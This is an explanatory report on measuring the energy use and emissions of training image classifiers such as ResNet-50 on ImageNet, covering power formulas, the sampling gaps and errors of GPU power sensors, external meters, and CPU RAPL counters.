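# The energy and carbon cost of training image classifiers on ImageNet

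## ImageNet training, power and energy: the basic quantities

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers use it to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Training a classifier on ImageNet uses one or more graphics processors (GPUs) for hours or days, and the electricity they draw costs money and causes carbon emissions. The amounts are modest for a single model, but they add up because so many people train one. Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, estimate from a count of publications that researchers trained models from scratch on ImageNet about 46,000 times between 2017 and 2025.

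### The dataset

In 2009 ImageNet held a little over 3 million images, when typical datasets held tens of thousands, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of the dataset, which drew entrants from more than fifty institutions (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The 2012 contest data became the standard training set, now called ImageNet-1K.

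ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes. The ImageNet project counts 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The classes are nearly equal in size, with 732 to 1,300 training images each, and every image is a JPEG file, according to ImageNet's page for the 2015 challenge. The test labels are not public, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation images.

Wilson and colleagues put the dataset's size at 130 GB. GluonCV's *Prepare the ImageNet dataset* lists a 138 GB training archive and a 6.3 GB validation archive, and some papers give 146 GB for the whole dataset. The figures probably differ because some include the validation images and others don't, and because people use "gigabyte" for two units that differ by about 7%. By any of these figures, the average image takes up a little over 100 kilobytes.

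ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik et al., 2021) says fewer people train on the full set because it takes up 1.3 TB, has no official validation set, and has overlapping labels (one chair is labeled "chair", another "furniture"). The paper's cleaned version drops the rarest classes and shrinks the images, which leaves 12.4 million images in 11,221 classes and takes up 250 GB. "Trained on ImageNet" can refer to any of these datasets, so the number of images can differ by a factor of about ten.

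### What happens in one training step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time. In each step the computer takes a small random batch of images, often 256, and does five things, which Mohan, Phanishayee and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training*, set out in order:

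1. The storage drive, or the main memory if the files are already there, supplies the compressed images.
2. The CPU, the computer's general-purpose processor, decompresses each JPEG and then crops it at random, resizes it and sometimes flips it.
3. The GPU runs the batch through the network and gets a prediction for each image.
4. A loss function turns the gap between predictions and correct labels into a single number.
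5. The GPU works out how each weight contributed to the loss (the gradients) and changes the weights accordingly.

When training uses several GPUs, each processes part of the batch, and they exchange gradients before updating the model's weights. Some software moves part of the image preparation from the CPU to the GPU.

An epoch is one pass over the whole training set, with a new random order and new random crops each time. At 256 images per batch, an epoch on ImageNet-1K takes 5,005 steps. Many training scripts also run the 50,000 validation images after each epoch. Validation adds only about 4% more images and needs no gradients, so it uses little extra energy, but a timer around the whole loop will include it.

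While the GPU computes on one batch, the CPU prepares the next ones and the drive reads the ones after that. The slowest of the three stages determines the throughput, which is the number of images processed per second.

### Four kinds of network

Most published energy figures for ImageNet concern a handful of model families.

The ResNet, or residual network, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and applies the same weights at every position. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* because extra layers could make a plain network less accurate. A plain 34-layer network did worse on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.5% error against 27.9%), even on the images it had trained on. The ResNet adds a shortcut around every few layers. If the layers compute F(x) from an input x, the block outputs F(x) + x, so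 when the best output is close to x, training can push the block's weights towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and versions with up to 152 layers followed. ResNet-50, with 50 layers, is the usual reference model in energy studies.

The vision transformer, or ViT, uses self-attention instead of convolution. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats them like words in a sentence. A 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches. Self-attention relates every patch to every other, so its computation grows with the square of the number of patches. ViT-Base, the smallest version in the paper, has 86 million weights. ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K, without strong measures against overfitting, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size.

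Swin, introduced in *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), is a transformer that avoids the quadratic growth by limiting attention to small windows. It starts from 4-by-4-pixel patches, and each patch attends only to patches in its own 7-by-7-patch window. The next layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders, and the network merges neighbouring patches as it gets deeper. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of patches, which multiplies the operations in the pairwise part of attention by sixteen in a ViT and by four in a Swin. The smallest version, Swin-T, needs about as many arithmetic operations per image as ResNet-50, though the two may still use different amounts of energy.

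Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet-50 piece by piece to resemble Swin, without adding attention. ConvNeXt splits the image into patches at the start and uses large 7-by-7 "depthwise" filters, each of which is applied to a single channel of the data. Before changing the architecture, they retrained the ResNet-50 with the longer, more elaborate procedure used for transformers, and its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%. The new procedure runs for 300 epochs instead of 90, so at the same energy per epoch it uses more than three times as much electricity.

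### Power, energy and four formulas

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts (joules per second). Energy is the total used over a period of time. A GPU that draws 300 watts uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in an hour; one kWh is 3.6 million joules. Even specialists can confuse the two. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, write of "power consumption in kilowatt-hours", although the kilowatt-hour is a unit of energy.

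Four formulas connect what one can measure during training with what one usually wants to know:

- time per epoch = training images ÷ throughput
- energy per epoch = average power × time per epoch
- energy per image = average power ÷ throughput
- emissions = energy in kWh × carbon intensity

The third follows from the first two, because substituting images ÷ throughput for the time and then dividing by the number of images cancels that number. The units also match, since joules per second divided by images per second gives joules per image. Carbon intensity is the mass of greenhouse gas, in CO2 equivalent, that the electricity supply emits per kWh.

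If a hypothetical GPU trains a model at 1,000 images per second and draws 300 watts on average, one epoch takes 1,281,167 ÷ 1,000 = 1,281 seconds, or a little over 21 minutes. The epoch uses 300 × 1,281 = about 384,000 joules, which is 0.107 kWh. Each image takes 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 joules. If the grid emits 400 grams per kWh, the epoch causes about 43 grams of emissions.

Ridnik and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on their cleaned ImageNet-21K at roughly 5,000 images per second, on a machine with eight GPUs. They had 11.8 million training images after setting aside 50 per class for validation, so the first formula gives 39 minutes per epoch, close to the 40 they report. The formulas can also be used to calculate speed and power from measured time and energy. Wilson and colleagues measured 40.7 minutes and 0.394 kWh per epoch for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. That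 implies about 525 images per second, 1.1 joules per image and an average power of 581 watts. The 581 watts is for the GPU and CPU together, and is much higher than the power of the GPU alone.

Power and throughput must therefore cover the same equipment. In the first case, eight GPUs together process 5,000 images per second, so dividing one GPU's wattage by that figure would understate the energy per image eightfold. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) account for this in their version of the second formula, which multiplies hours by the number of processors, the average power of each, and a factor for cooling and other data-centre overhead.

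### Why a lower-power model can use more energy

A slower model saves energy only if its power falls by a larger factor than its time per image rises. Suppose a second model draws 250 watts on the same GPU but processes 500 images per second. Its power is 17% lower than the first model's, but its epoch takes twice as long, so it uses 0.5 joules per image, two-thirds more than the first model.

A slower training run can use less energy if it draws less power. *NPU Offloading of a Frozen Visual Encoder for Robot Policy Training* (2026) describes moving part of a training job from a GPU to a neural processing unit, a low-power chip for running neural networks. Each sample took 37.7% longer, but the combined power of the two chips fell by 47.7%. Energy per sample was therefore 1.377 × 0.523 = 0.72 of the original, consistent with the reported saving of 27.9%. In *Accelerated Training on Low-Power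 Edge Devices* (2025), a small ResNet finished training sooner with no power limit but used less energy under a limit.

On fixed hardware, time is often a good proxy for energy. *Green MLOps to Green GenOps* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) explains that energy is power added up over time, so it is proportional to time when power is constant. But power changes with the model and the settings. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), which includes experiments with a ResNet, GPUs drew more power when they processed more samples per hour. Time is therefore a fair guide to energy for repeated runs of the same job, but comparing two models also requires knowing the power each one draws.

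Training most often combines low power with high energy use when the GPU has to wait for images to be read and decoded. Such training is called input-bound. According to Mohan and colleagues, if the drive can supply F images per second, the CPU can prepare P and the GPU can process G, the GPU stalls whenever G exceeds the smaller of F and P.

Slow image preparation delays light models the most, because the GPU finishes each of their batches so quickly. In the same study, three or four CPU cores were enough to keep one GPU busy with ResNet-50, while lighter models such as ResNet-18 and AlexNet needed 12 to 24. With eight GPUs and three cores per GPU, ResNet-18 training spent about half of each epoch waiting for images to be prepared. Storage can also be the bottleneck, particularly when the dataset does not fit in main memory. One common cloud machine has 61 GB of memory, less than half of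 what ImageNet-1K needs, so much of the dataset must be reread from the drive in every epoch.

A GPU draws static power whenever it is on, even while it waits for data. *Energy Calculus* (2026) points out that a GPU at 10% utilization therefore draws well over 10% of its peak power. In the invented example, suppose the first model runs on a machine whose CPU can prepare only 500 images per second. The GPU then works half the time at 300 watts and idles the other half at, say, 100 watts. Its average power falls to 200 watts, but the energy per image rises by a third.

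| Invented case | Average power | Throughput | Time per epoch | Energy per epoch | Energy per image | Emissions at 400 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 300 W | 1,000 images/s | 21 min | 0.107 kWh | 0.3 J | 43 g |
| Second model | 250 W | 500 images/s | 43 min | 0.178 kWh | 0.5 J | 71 g |
| First model, input-bound | 200 W | 500 images/s | 43 min | 0.142 kWh | 0.4 J | 57 g |

The case with the lowest power does not use the least energy. In *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation*, Jagannadharao, Beckage and colleagues (2024) studied many network designs and settings and found that such input stalls mattered far more for energy than the computation itself. An input-bound run gives an accurate measurement of that machine but little information about the model.

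### Why people began to measure this

By 2016, two groups had studied the energy or power use of image classifiers, and one of them covered training as well as inference. The subject reached a wide audience only in 2019, through work on language models. Strubell and colleagues trained several of these models for up to a day each while repeatedly sampling GPU and CPU power, then multiplied the average power by the full training times in the original papers. For a large translation model, this gave 1,515 watts for 84 hours, or 201 kWh after an allowance for data-centre overhead, and 192 pounds of CO2-equivalent. The figure people remembered was 626,155 pounds, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, for an automated search for a better version of that model.

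Patterson and colleagues later cut that estimate by a factor of 88. They used much the same formulas, but applied them to the search as Google had actually run it, on the hardware and in the data centre it had used. The weak point of such estimates was the inputs, which outsiders had to guess because the original paper did not include them.

A month after Strubell's paper, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed a research agenda to address the same concern in *Green AI*. They used "Red AI" for research that gains accuracy by using ever more computation, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without increasing computation, or while reducing it. Of the papers they sampled from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, 75% aimed at accuracy and only 20% claimed a gain in efficiency. Schwartz and colleagues wanted researchers to judge papers on efficiency as well as accuracy.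 A 2025 systematic review, also titled *Green AI*, finds that most authors still cite their definition of the term.

Schwartz and colleagues modelled the cost of a result as proportional to the product of the cost of processing one example, the size of the dataset and the number of experiments. If cost is measured in joules, multiplying the first two factors gives the energy of one epoch. They recommended counting arithmetic operations rather than joules, because electricity use depends on the hardware and they thought this made it an unfair basis for comparing models. The objection is reasonable, since a figure in kWh describes a model on a particular machine and does not transfer to another machine without a new measurement. But an operation count omits the electricity a GPU uses while it waits.

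## Reading power from the GPU

The energy used in an epoch is the average power multiplied by the time. The easiest way to measure the power is with a sensor on the GPU's circuit board, which can be read with NVIDIA's free software. This sensor is usually accurate to within about 5% over a full epoch, but it can be wrong by tens of percent over a few seconds. One reason is that on the A100 and H100, two NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, it samples the power only a quarter of the time.

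### How a GPU measures its own power

A GPU on a plug-in card gets most of its power at 12 volts, through cables from the computer's power supply. The slot on the motherboard can supply up to 75 watts more. Power is voltage times current, and current is harder to measure than voltage. Card makers therefore put shunt resistors, each with a very small, known resistance, in the supply path. A chip called a current monitor measures the voltage across a resistor and divides it by the resistance to get the current, using Ohm's law.

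Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several GPUs apart and found shunt resistors on cards from the Kepler generation onward. The resistors on an RTX 2060 Super, a gaming card, are 5 milliohms each. If one of them carried 150 watts at 12 volts, the current would be 12.5 amps and the voltage across the resistor 0.0625 volts. If the true resistance is 5% below the nominal value, both the voltage and the power reading are 5% too low at every load. Some overclockers exploit this by short-circuiting the shunts, so that the card registers too little current and draws more power than its limit should allow.

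Yang and colleagues found no shunts on older Fermi cards or on some cheap later ones. These cards either don't report power or estimate it from how busy the parts of the chip are.

### What NVML and nvidia-smi report

NVIDIA gives access to the sensor through NVML, a software library, and nvidia-smi, a command-line program built on it. Three of the readings are useful for training:

- **Instantaneous power** is the last measured draw of the whole board, in watts.
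- **Average power** is the draw of the whole board over the last second. NVIDIA supports it on the Ampere generation and newer, except for the GA100, the chip inside the A100.
- **Cumulative energy** is the number of millijoules the GPU has used since the driver last loaded. NVIDIA supports it on the Volta generation and newer.

All three cover the GPU and its memory, but not the CPU or the rest of the computer.

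The most obvious NVML function for reading power returns different quantities on different GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), it returns a one-second average on Ampere and newer chips, except the A100, and the instantaneous value on the A100 and older chips. The same script therefore records instantaneous power on an A100 and average power on an H100. NVIDIA has since added separate options for the two, and a script that requests one of them by name avoids the problem.

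On chips that combine a GPU with a CPU, a GPU power reading can include the CPU's power. Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" reading on one such chip, the GH200, was always higher than the "average" one. When they loaded the CPU and the GPU separately and then together, the instant reading responded to both. It covered the whole package, while the average covered only the GPU. NVIDIA's current manual lists "module" power, which includes an attached NVIDIA CPU, separately from GPU power.

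### How much of the time the sensor covers

The word "instantaneous" is also misleading. Yang and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies that relied on NVIDIA's power readings. Five didn't describe how they measured power, and the other two assumed that the sensor sampled evenly. To find out how the sensor behaves, they tested over 70 NVIDIA GPUs, spanning more than 25 models and 12 generations.

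Their test program switches a GPU between heavy load and idle, so its true power follows a square wave whose height and period the experimenter can set. For the roughly 20 GPUs they had physical access to, they also put a meter between the power supply and the card. The meter's own software gave ten readings a second, so they wrote a replacement that logged 5,000 a second.

The first test measured how often the power reading changes by polling nvidia-smi rapidly and timing how long each value stayed the same. The reading changed every 20 milliseconds on a V100 and about every 100 milliseconds on an A100.

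The second test measured how much of that interval each value covers. If the square wave has the same period as the sensor's updates, a value averaged over the whole interval always includes one full cycle, and the reading stays flat at the midpoint between high and low. An RTX 3090 behaved this way. On an A100 the reading swung up and down, so each value had to cover only part of the interval. In simulations of sensors with different averaging windows, a window of 25 milliseconds out of every 100 best reproduced the A100's readings.

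| GPU and reading | New value every | Each value averages over | Share of time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta (including V100) | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| Turing | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| Other Ampere, and Ada, instantaneous | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| Other Ampere, and Ada, average | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | 100% |
| H100, instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
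| H100, average | 100 ms | 1,000 ms | unclear |
| GH200, GPU part | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |

On the older Kepler and Maxwell cards, readings spread each change in power over a longer time. The averaging period can also depend on the driver version. On most Ampere and Ada cards, the default reading was a one-second average before driver 530, a 100-millisecond average in that version, and a one-second average afterwards.

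The H100's average reading is hard to classify. Yang and colleagues describe the average as a running mean of the instantaneous values. If that holds on the H100, the average is smoother than those values but has the same gaps.

The gaps can make the reported power vary widely for identical work. Yang and colleagues ran the same workload four times in a row on an A100, taking 325 milliseconds in all, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

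### The error is a percentage

Even under a steady load, when timing didn't matter, the readings differed from the external meter's. NVIDIA's documentation at the time listed the accuracy as within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found an error proportional to the power, mostly within 5% either way. The tolerance of the shunt resistors would produce this kind of error. An error of 5% is 5 watts at 100 watts, but 35 watts at the 700 watts an H100 can draw.

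NVIDIA's current nvidia-smi manual gives no accuracy figure alongside the power readings. The NVML guide gives a figure of 5%, but only for Fermi and Kepler GPUs.

Neither a card's model nor its manufacturer predicted the size or direction of the error, so the only way to know whether a card reads high or low is to test it. On any one card, however, the relation between reported and true power was almost perfectly linear.

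Comparing two models on one GPU is safer than comparing one model on two GPUs, because a constant percentage error in a card's readings cancels out of the ratio. Suppose one model draws 300 watts and another 330, and the card reads 5% low. The readings are 285 and 313.5 watts, and the second is still 10% higher than the first. If the 300-watt model runs on two cards, one reading 5% high and the other 5% low, the readings are 315 and 285 watts, which differ by more than 10% even though the true power is the same. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares two versions of a model on the same machine for this reason.

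In *Processing Energy Modeling for Neural Network Based Image Compression*, Herglotz, Brand and colleagues (2023) measured the energy used by 440 image-compression jobs on a PC with a Quadro RTX 4000, using both nvidia-smi and a laboratory meter at the PC's power supply. Apart from a constant offset for the rest of the PC, the two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.9986, and the researchers concluded that nvidia-smi was accurate under their conditions. The correlation shows that the sensor ranked the jobs reliably, but it cannot reveal a proportional error, because readings that were all 5% low would correlate just as well.

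Only the proportional error cancels this way. Two models on the same GPU usually take different amounts of time per training step, so an error from gaps in sampling can affect one and not the other.

### A procedure for short measurements

Yang and colleagues then examined energy measurements, which combine errors in timing with the error in power. When they repeated a short program only a few times on an RTX 3090, the sensor badly underestimated the energy because its readings lagged behind the work. With more repetitions, the average error settled at about −5%, the card's error under steady load.

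On an A100, repeating the load was not always enough to get an accurate reading. It worked for a load with a period of 25 milliseconds, because each of the sensor's measurement windows covered one complete cycle. But with a period of 100 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%, because every window fell on the same part of the cycle. Which part depended on chance, since the sensor's schedule starts when the computer boots and the user cannot control it. Inserting a few 25-millisecond delays between repetitions brought the standard deviation below 5%, because each delay shifts the load relative to the sensor's schedule and the windows then fall on a different part of the cycle.

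From these experiments they derived a procedure:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least 5 seconds. If the sensor has gaps, insert eight delays, evenly spaced among the repetitions.
2. Do this four times, with a random pause before each new trial.
3. Discard the repetitions that fall within the rise time, while the reading is still climbing to its full level. Shift the remaining readings to line up with the work they describe.

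On the RTX 3090, the third step means discarding the first 250 milliseconds when using the instantaneous reading, or the first 1,250 milliseconds when using the one-second average. Each instantaneous value also needs to be shifted 100 milliseconds earlier, because it describes the interval that has just ended.

They tested the procedure on nine real programs, including a ResNet-50, an object detector and the language model BERT, using an A100 and both of the RTX 3090's power readings. Running each program once and accepting nvidia-smi's figures gave an average error of 39.27%, with some errors as high as 70%. The procedure cut the average to 4.89%. The remaining errors were −4.70% and −4.53% for the two RTX 3090 readings and −5.43% for the A100, in line with each card's error under steady load. When they also used the external meter to correct for the steady-load error, almost no error remained.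 The procedure had therefore removed the timing errors and left only the error due to the resistors, which repetition cannot reduce.

Other groups use a similar minimum duration. Herglotz and colleagues repeated each job until it had run for more than 5 seconds. *Kareus* (2026), which describes a system for reducing training energy, also uses 5-second windows, because its energy readings are stable by then. Both also control the temperature, since a hot GPU draws more power for the same work. Herglotz and colleagues heated their GPU to 80 °C before measuring, while *Kareus* lets the GPU cool for 5 seconds between tests.

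### What the gaps mean for training

The 39% error applies to short programs that run once. An epoch on ImageNet repeats a similar step thousands of times and lasts minutes or hours, far longer than the 5-second minimum. Missing three-quarters of the time then adds little error to the average, as long as the readings fall on different parts of the step.

Wilson and colleagues' ResNet-50 processed about 525 images per second on an A100. At that speed, a batch of 256 takes 488 milliseconds. Suppose the GPU draws 400 watts for 438 milliseconds of each step, then 100 watts for 50 milliseconds while it waits for images. Its true average power would then be 369 watts.

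The sensor takes a reading every 100 milliseconds. Five readings take 500 milliseconds, 12 more than the step, so each group of five falls 12 milliseconds later in the step than the group before. After about 4 seconds, the windows have covered every part of the step. The 40.7-minute epoch includes more than 24,000 readings, which average very close to 369 watts.

If the step takes exactly 500 milliseconds, the drift disappears and the five readings in each step always fall at the same points, so taking more readings does not make the average more accurate. If the GPU draws 400 watts for 450 milliseconds and 100 watts during a 50-millisecond wait, the true average is 370 watts. If all five windows miss the wait, the sensor gives 400 watts, 8% too high. If one of them falls entirely within the wait, it gives 340 watts, 8% too low.

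The worst case is a step of exactly 100 milliseconds, because the sensor is then read once per step, always at the same point. If the GPU draws 400 watts for the first half of the step and 100 watts for the second, it averages 250 watts. The sensor can report 400 watts throughout, 100 watts throughout, or anything in between, depending on when the training started.

| Invented step on an A100 | True average | Average of the readings | Error |
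|---|---|---|---|
| 488 ms: 438 at 400 W, 50 at 100 W | 369 W | about 369 W | close to 0 |
| Exactly 500 ms: 450 at 400 W, 50 at 100 W | 370 W | 340 to 400 W | −8% to +8% |
| Exactly 100 ms: 50 at 400 W, 50 at 100 W | 250 W | 100 to 400 W | −60% to +60% |

The step time and the sensor's interval are unlikely to match perfectly for a whole epoch. With 100-millisecond steps, the 5,005 steps of an epoch take about 500 seconds. If each step is 0.1 milliseconds longer than the sensor's interval, the readings drift through the whole step about every 100 seconds, or five times per epoch, and the error averages out. In a 5-second test, the same drift covers only 5 milliseconds, so the result can still be wrong by 60%. A quick benchmark of a fast model is therefore much riskier than a full epoch, even though both contain many steps.

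Polling too rarely makes the measurement less reliable. A program that reads an A100's power once a second measures only 25 milliseconds out of every 1,000, or 2.5% of the run. Every reading would then fall at the same point in the 500-millisecond step, and the reported average could be anywhere from 100 to 400 watts. Polling more often than the sensor updates adds no information, because it returns the same value again.

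The size of the error also depends on how much the power varies within a step. If the GPU draws a steady 390 to 400 watts, it hardly matters which quarter of the time the sensor covers. Input-bound training is more prone to error because the GPU repeatedly waits for data. The argument also assumes that the readings are otherwise accurate, but *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) reports poor per-epoch figures from nvidia-smi on an H100 machine.

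### The energy counter

With the cumulative energy counter, a training script doesn't need to poll power. It can read the counter at the start and end of an epoch and subtract. Dividing the difference in millijoules by 3.6 billion gives kilowatt-hours.

The counter also updates in steps. *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) reports a median interval of just over 100 milliseconds on two H100s, whether they were busy or idle. At 300 watts, a delay of 100 milliseconds amounts to 30 joules, which is 2% of the energy in a 5-second measurement but under 0.01% of the energy in a 21-minute epoch. *MelT* (2026) measures very short audio computations, so it repeats each one until the counter has advanced at least 30 times. In that study, the counter agreed to within 1% with an estimate from sampled power and time.

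For short intervals, the counter is clearly better than the one-second average. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) therefore uses it as the main measure and the power readings only as a rough check.

It is less clear whether the counter fills the gaps on the A100 and H100. The 1% agreement in *MelT* is between two readings from the same board, so it would not reveal an error common to both. Yang and colleagues checked the power readings against their meter but did not check the counter. The H100's counter updates at about the same rate as its power reading, so both may depend on the same samples. If they do, the counter has the same weakness when steps match the sensor's interval. It presumably has the resistor error in any case, because it has no other way to measure current.

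*Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that the energy counter was missing on the workstation Ampere cards available for that study, although NVIDIA lists it for Volta and newer. It was present on some Blackwell server cards, although nvidia-smi's list of fields had suggested otherwise. The study's software therefore queries NVML directly, falls back on sampled power if there is no counter, and records which method produced each figure. It also rejects zero readings, since a broken counter would otherwise make a training run appear to use no energy.

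A script should also take both readings while the driver stays loaded. On Linux, the driver can unload when no program is using the GPU, which resets the counter to zero. Training normally keeps the driver loaded, so this mainly affects someone who reads the counter by hand before and after a run. NVIDIA's persistence mode, which is off by default, prevents the driver from unloading.

### External meters

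Only an external meter can reveal a scale error in a card's own power sensor. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) presents an open design for one, with parts that cost less than €100. The meter takes 20,000 readings a second, compared with about ten from NVIDIA's sensor. Its modules measure voltage and current in the power cable and in the slot. The slot measurement requires a modified adapter between the card and the motherboard. Each module measures current with a Hall sensor, which detects the current's magnetic field, rather than with a shunt.

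The worst-case error is 5 watts for the cable module, 4.2 watts for the slot's 12-volt supply and 1.2 watts for its 3.3-volt supply. If all three errors reached their maximum in the same direction, the total would be 10.4 watts, or about 3.5% of a 300-watt load. Much of the error is random noise, so averaging many samples reduces it. In a 50-hour test, the average reading drifted by no more than 0.09 watts, so the meter should need calibrating only once.

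van der Vlugt and colleagues compared it with the built-in sensor of an RTX 4000 Ada, on a load that ran for about two seconds. NVIDIA's instantaneous reading followed the meter reasonably well but missed brief dips in power between phases of the work. The one-second average was useless for a job this short. For an epoch, such detail matters little. The meter's greater value there is as a check on the card's scale, which one could do once and then apply to all later readings. It needs physical access to the machine, however, so it is no help to someone who rents a GPU in the cloud.

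### AMD and Blackwell GPUs

Van der Vlugt and colleagues found that the power readings from AMD's Radeon Pro W7700 closely matched their meter. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) reports square-wave tests on AMD's data-centre chips, using 512 MI250X GPUs in the Frontier supercomputer and 480 MI300A chips in another system.

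The energy counters on the MI250X and MI300A update every millisecond, a hundred times as often as the H100's. The power readings lag behind: after a sudden change from idle to full load, the MI250X's took a few seconds to catch up, and the MI300A's took about half a second. McDaniel and colleagues tracked changes in power much more closely by reading the energy counter twice in quick succession and dividing the difference by the time between readings. On AMD hardware, the energy counter is therefore a better source than the power reading, even for measuring power.

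Frontier also has sensors outside the GPU package, and the power derived from the GPU's counter was about 9% lower than the power they measured. Most of this gap is probably conversion loss rather than sensor error. The outer sensors measure electricity before a final conversion to a lower voltage, which wastes 5 to 10%, and the inner ones measure it afterwards.

AMD's readings also differ in what they cover. Each MI250X contains two chips that work as separate GPUs, but it reports one power figure for the pair. If two training jobs run on the two halves, that figure doesn't separate their energy use. The MI300A's figure covers the GPU, a CPU and their shared memory.

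Researchers have published many power readings for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs but less about how accurate those readings are. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reads the power of B200 and B300 GPUs through NVML 20 times a second, on one GPU per machine, and assumes that the other seven draw about the same. These GPUs are rated at 1,000 and 1,100 watts, so a 5% error at full power would be 50 watts or more. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reads the energy counters of two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards ten times a second and uses separate sensors in the server for the other components. It compares two sources of CPU power, but that comparison doesn't show how accurate the GPU readings are.

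Anyone with a Blackwell GPU, even a rented one, can check with software alone whether its sensor has gaps. Yang and colleagues got nearly the same averaging windows when they used the known shape of the square wave in place of the meter's data. Measuring the scale error still requires a meter. Until someone measures it on these cards, 5% is a reasonable guess based on older generations.

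## Counting the rest of the machine and checking tracking software

A GPU's power sensor doesn't measure the electricity used during training by the CPU, main memory, drives, fans and power supply, or to cool the building. On one server with four H100s, the GPUs accounted for less than half of the total. Tracking programs such as Carbontracker and CodeCarbon add some of the missing parts, but they still tend to underestimate the total. On one workstation, CodeCarbon's totals were 20 to 30% lower than a meter's.

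### Four measurement boundaries

A measurement boundary is the list of equipment whose electricity a figure counts. Four are common, and each includes everything in the one before.

| Boundary | What it adds | Source of the figure | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | The GPU and its own memory | NVML | Comparing models or settings on one machine |
| GPU, CPU and main memory | The processor and memory modules | NVML plus the CPU's energy counters, or a tracker | Comparing ways of loading and preparing images |
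| Whole server | Motherboard, drives, fans and power-supply losses | A meter at the wall | Finding the electricity a run used, or comparing machines |
| Server plus building | Cooling and power distribution | Server energy × PUE | Estimating the emissions of a run in a data centre |

Measuring only the GPU's energy can be misleading when a change moves work from one chip to another. Suppose decoding JPEGs on the GPU instead of the CPU raises the GPU's power by 20 watts and lowers the CPU's by 40, at the same speed. The GPU then uses more energy per image, but the whole machine uses less.

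No standard multiplier converts a GPU's energy use into the whole machine's, because the GPU's share varies between machines. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020), in *Carbontracker*, trained medical-image models on a computer with one TITAN RTX GPU and two Intel CPUs. The GPU used 50 to 60% of the energy they measured, and the CPUs and memory used the rest. They also cite tests on a Lenovo GPU server, where the GPUs used about 70% of the power, the CPU 15% and the memory 10%.

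### The CPU's energy counters

Modern Intel and AMD processors have RAPL ("running average power limit") energy counters. On Linux, a script can read a counter in microjoules from a file and subtract an earlier reading from a later one, as with the GPU's energy counter.

Unlike the GPU's counter, this one can fill up and restart from zero within minutes. CodeCarbon's *RAPL Metrics* gives the counter on an AMD Threadripper desktop 234 seconds to fill at 280 watts, which is about 65,500 joules. At the 172 watts this processor drew under full load, the counter would restart about every six minutes. A script that read it only at the start and end of a 40-minute epoch would miss most of the energy. Trackers avoid this by reading it every few seconds.

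RAPL also reports power for several overlapping "domains". The package domain covers the whole processor, the core domain covers only its computing cores, and on some Intel machines a platform domain covers the package plus parts of the motherboard. On one laptop under load, the platform reading was 24.7 watts, the package 21.4 and the cores 15.4. Adding them gives over 61 watts, but the battery was supplying only 27. CodeCarbon uses the package figure alone by default. On some AMD processors, two parts of the chip both report the same total. On the Threadripper, CodeCarbon once added two identical readings of 68 watts and got 137 watts for the CPU, while the entire computer was drawing 125 watts at the wall. Current versions look for such duplicates and drop them.

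The package reading seems accurate on servers. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, by Kocher and colleagues, describes RAPL as generally accurate on server processors newer than Intel's Sandy Bridge generation, because Intel switched from modelling the power to measuring it. However, Hubblo's *Explanation on RAPL / Running Average Power Limit domains* treats at least some of the numbers as estimates. The scope of the memory reading is less clear. Hubblo takes it to cover the memory modules, whereas CodeCarbon's documentation says it covers only the controller that manages them.

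RAPL leaves out the drives, fans, motherboard and power-supply losses, and the power it misses grows with load. When the Threadripper was nearly idle, a wall meter showed 100 watts and RAPL showed 30 to 39. With the CPU fully loaded, the figures were about 280 and 172 watts. The gap rose from about 65 watts to 108, so adding a fixed allowance based on the idle machine would underestimate the total.

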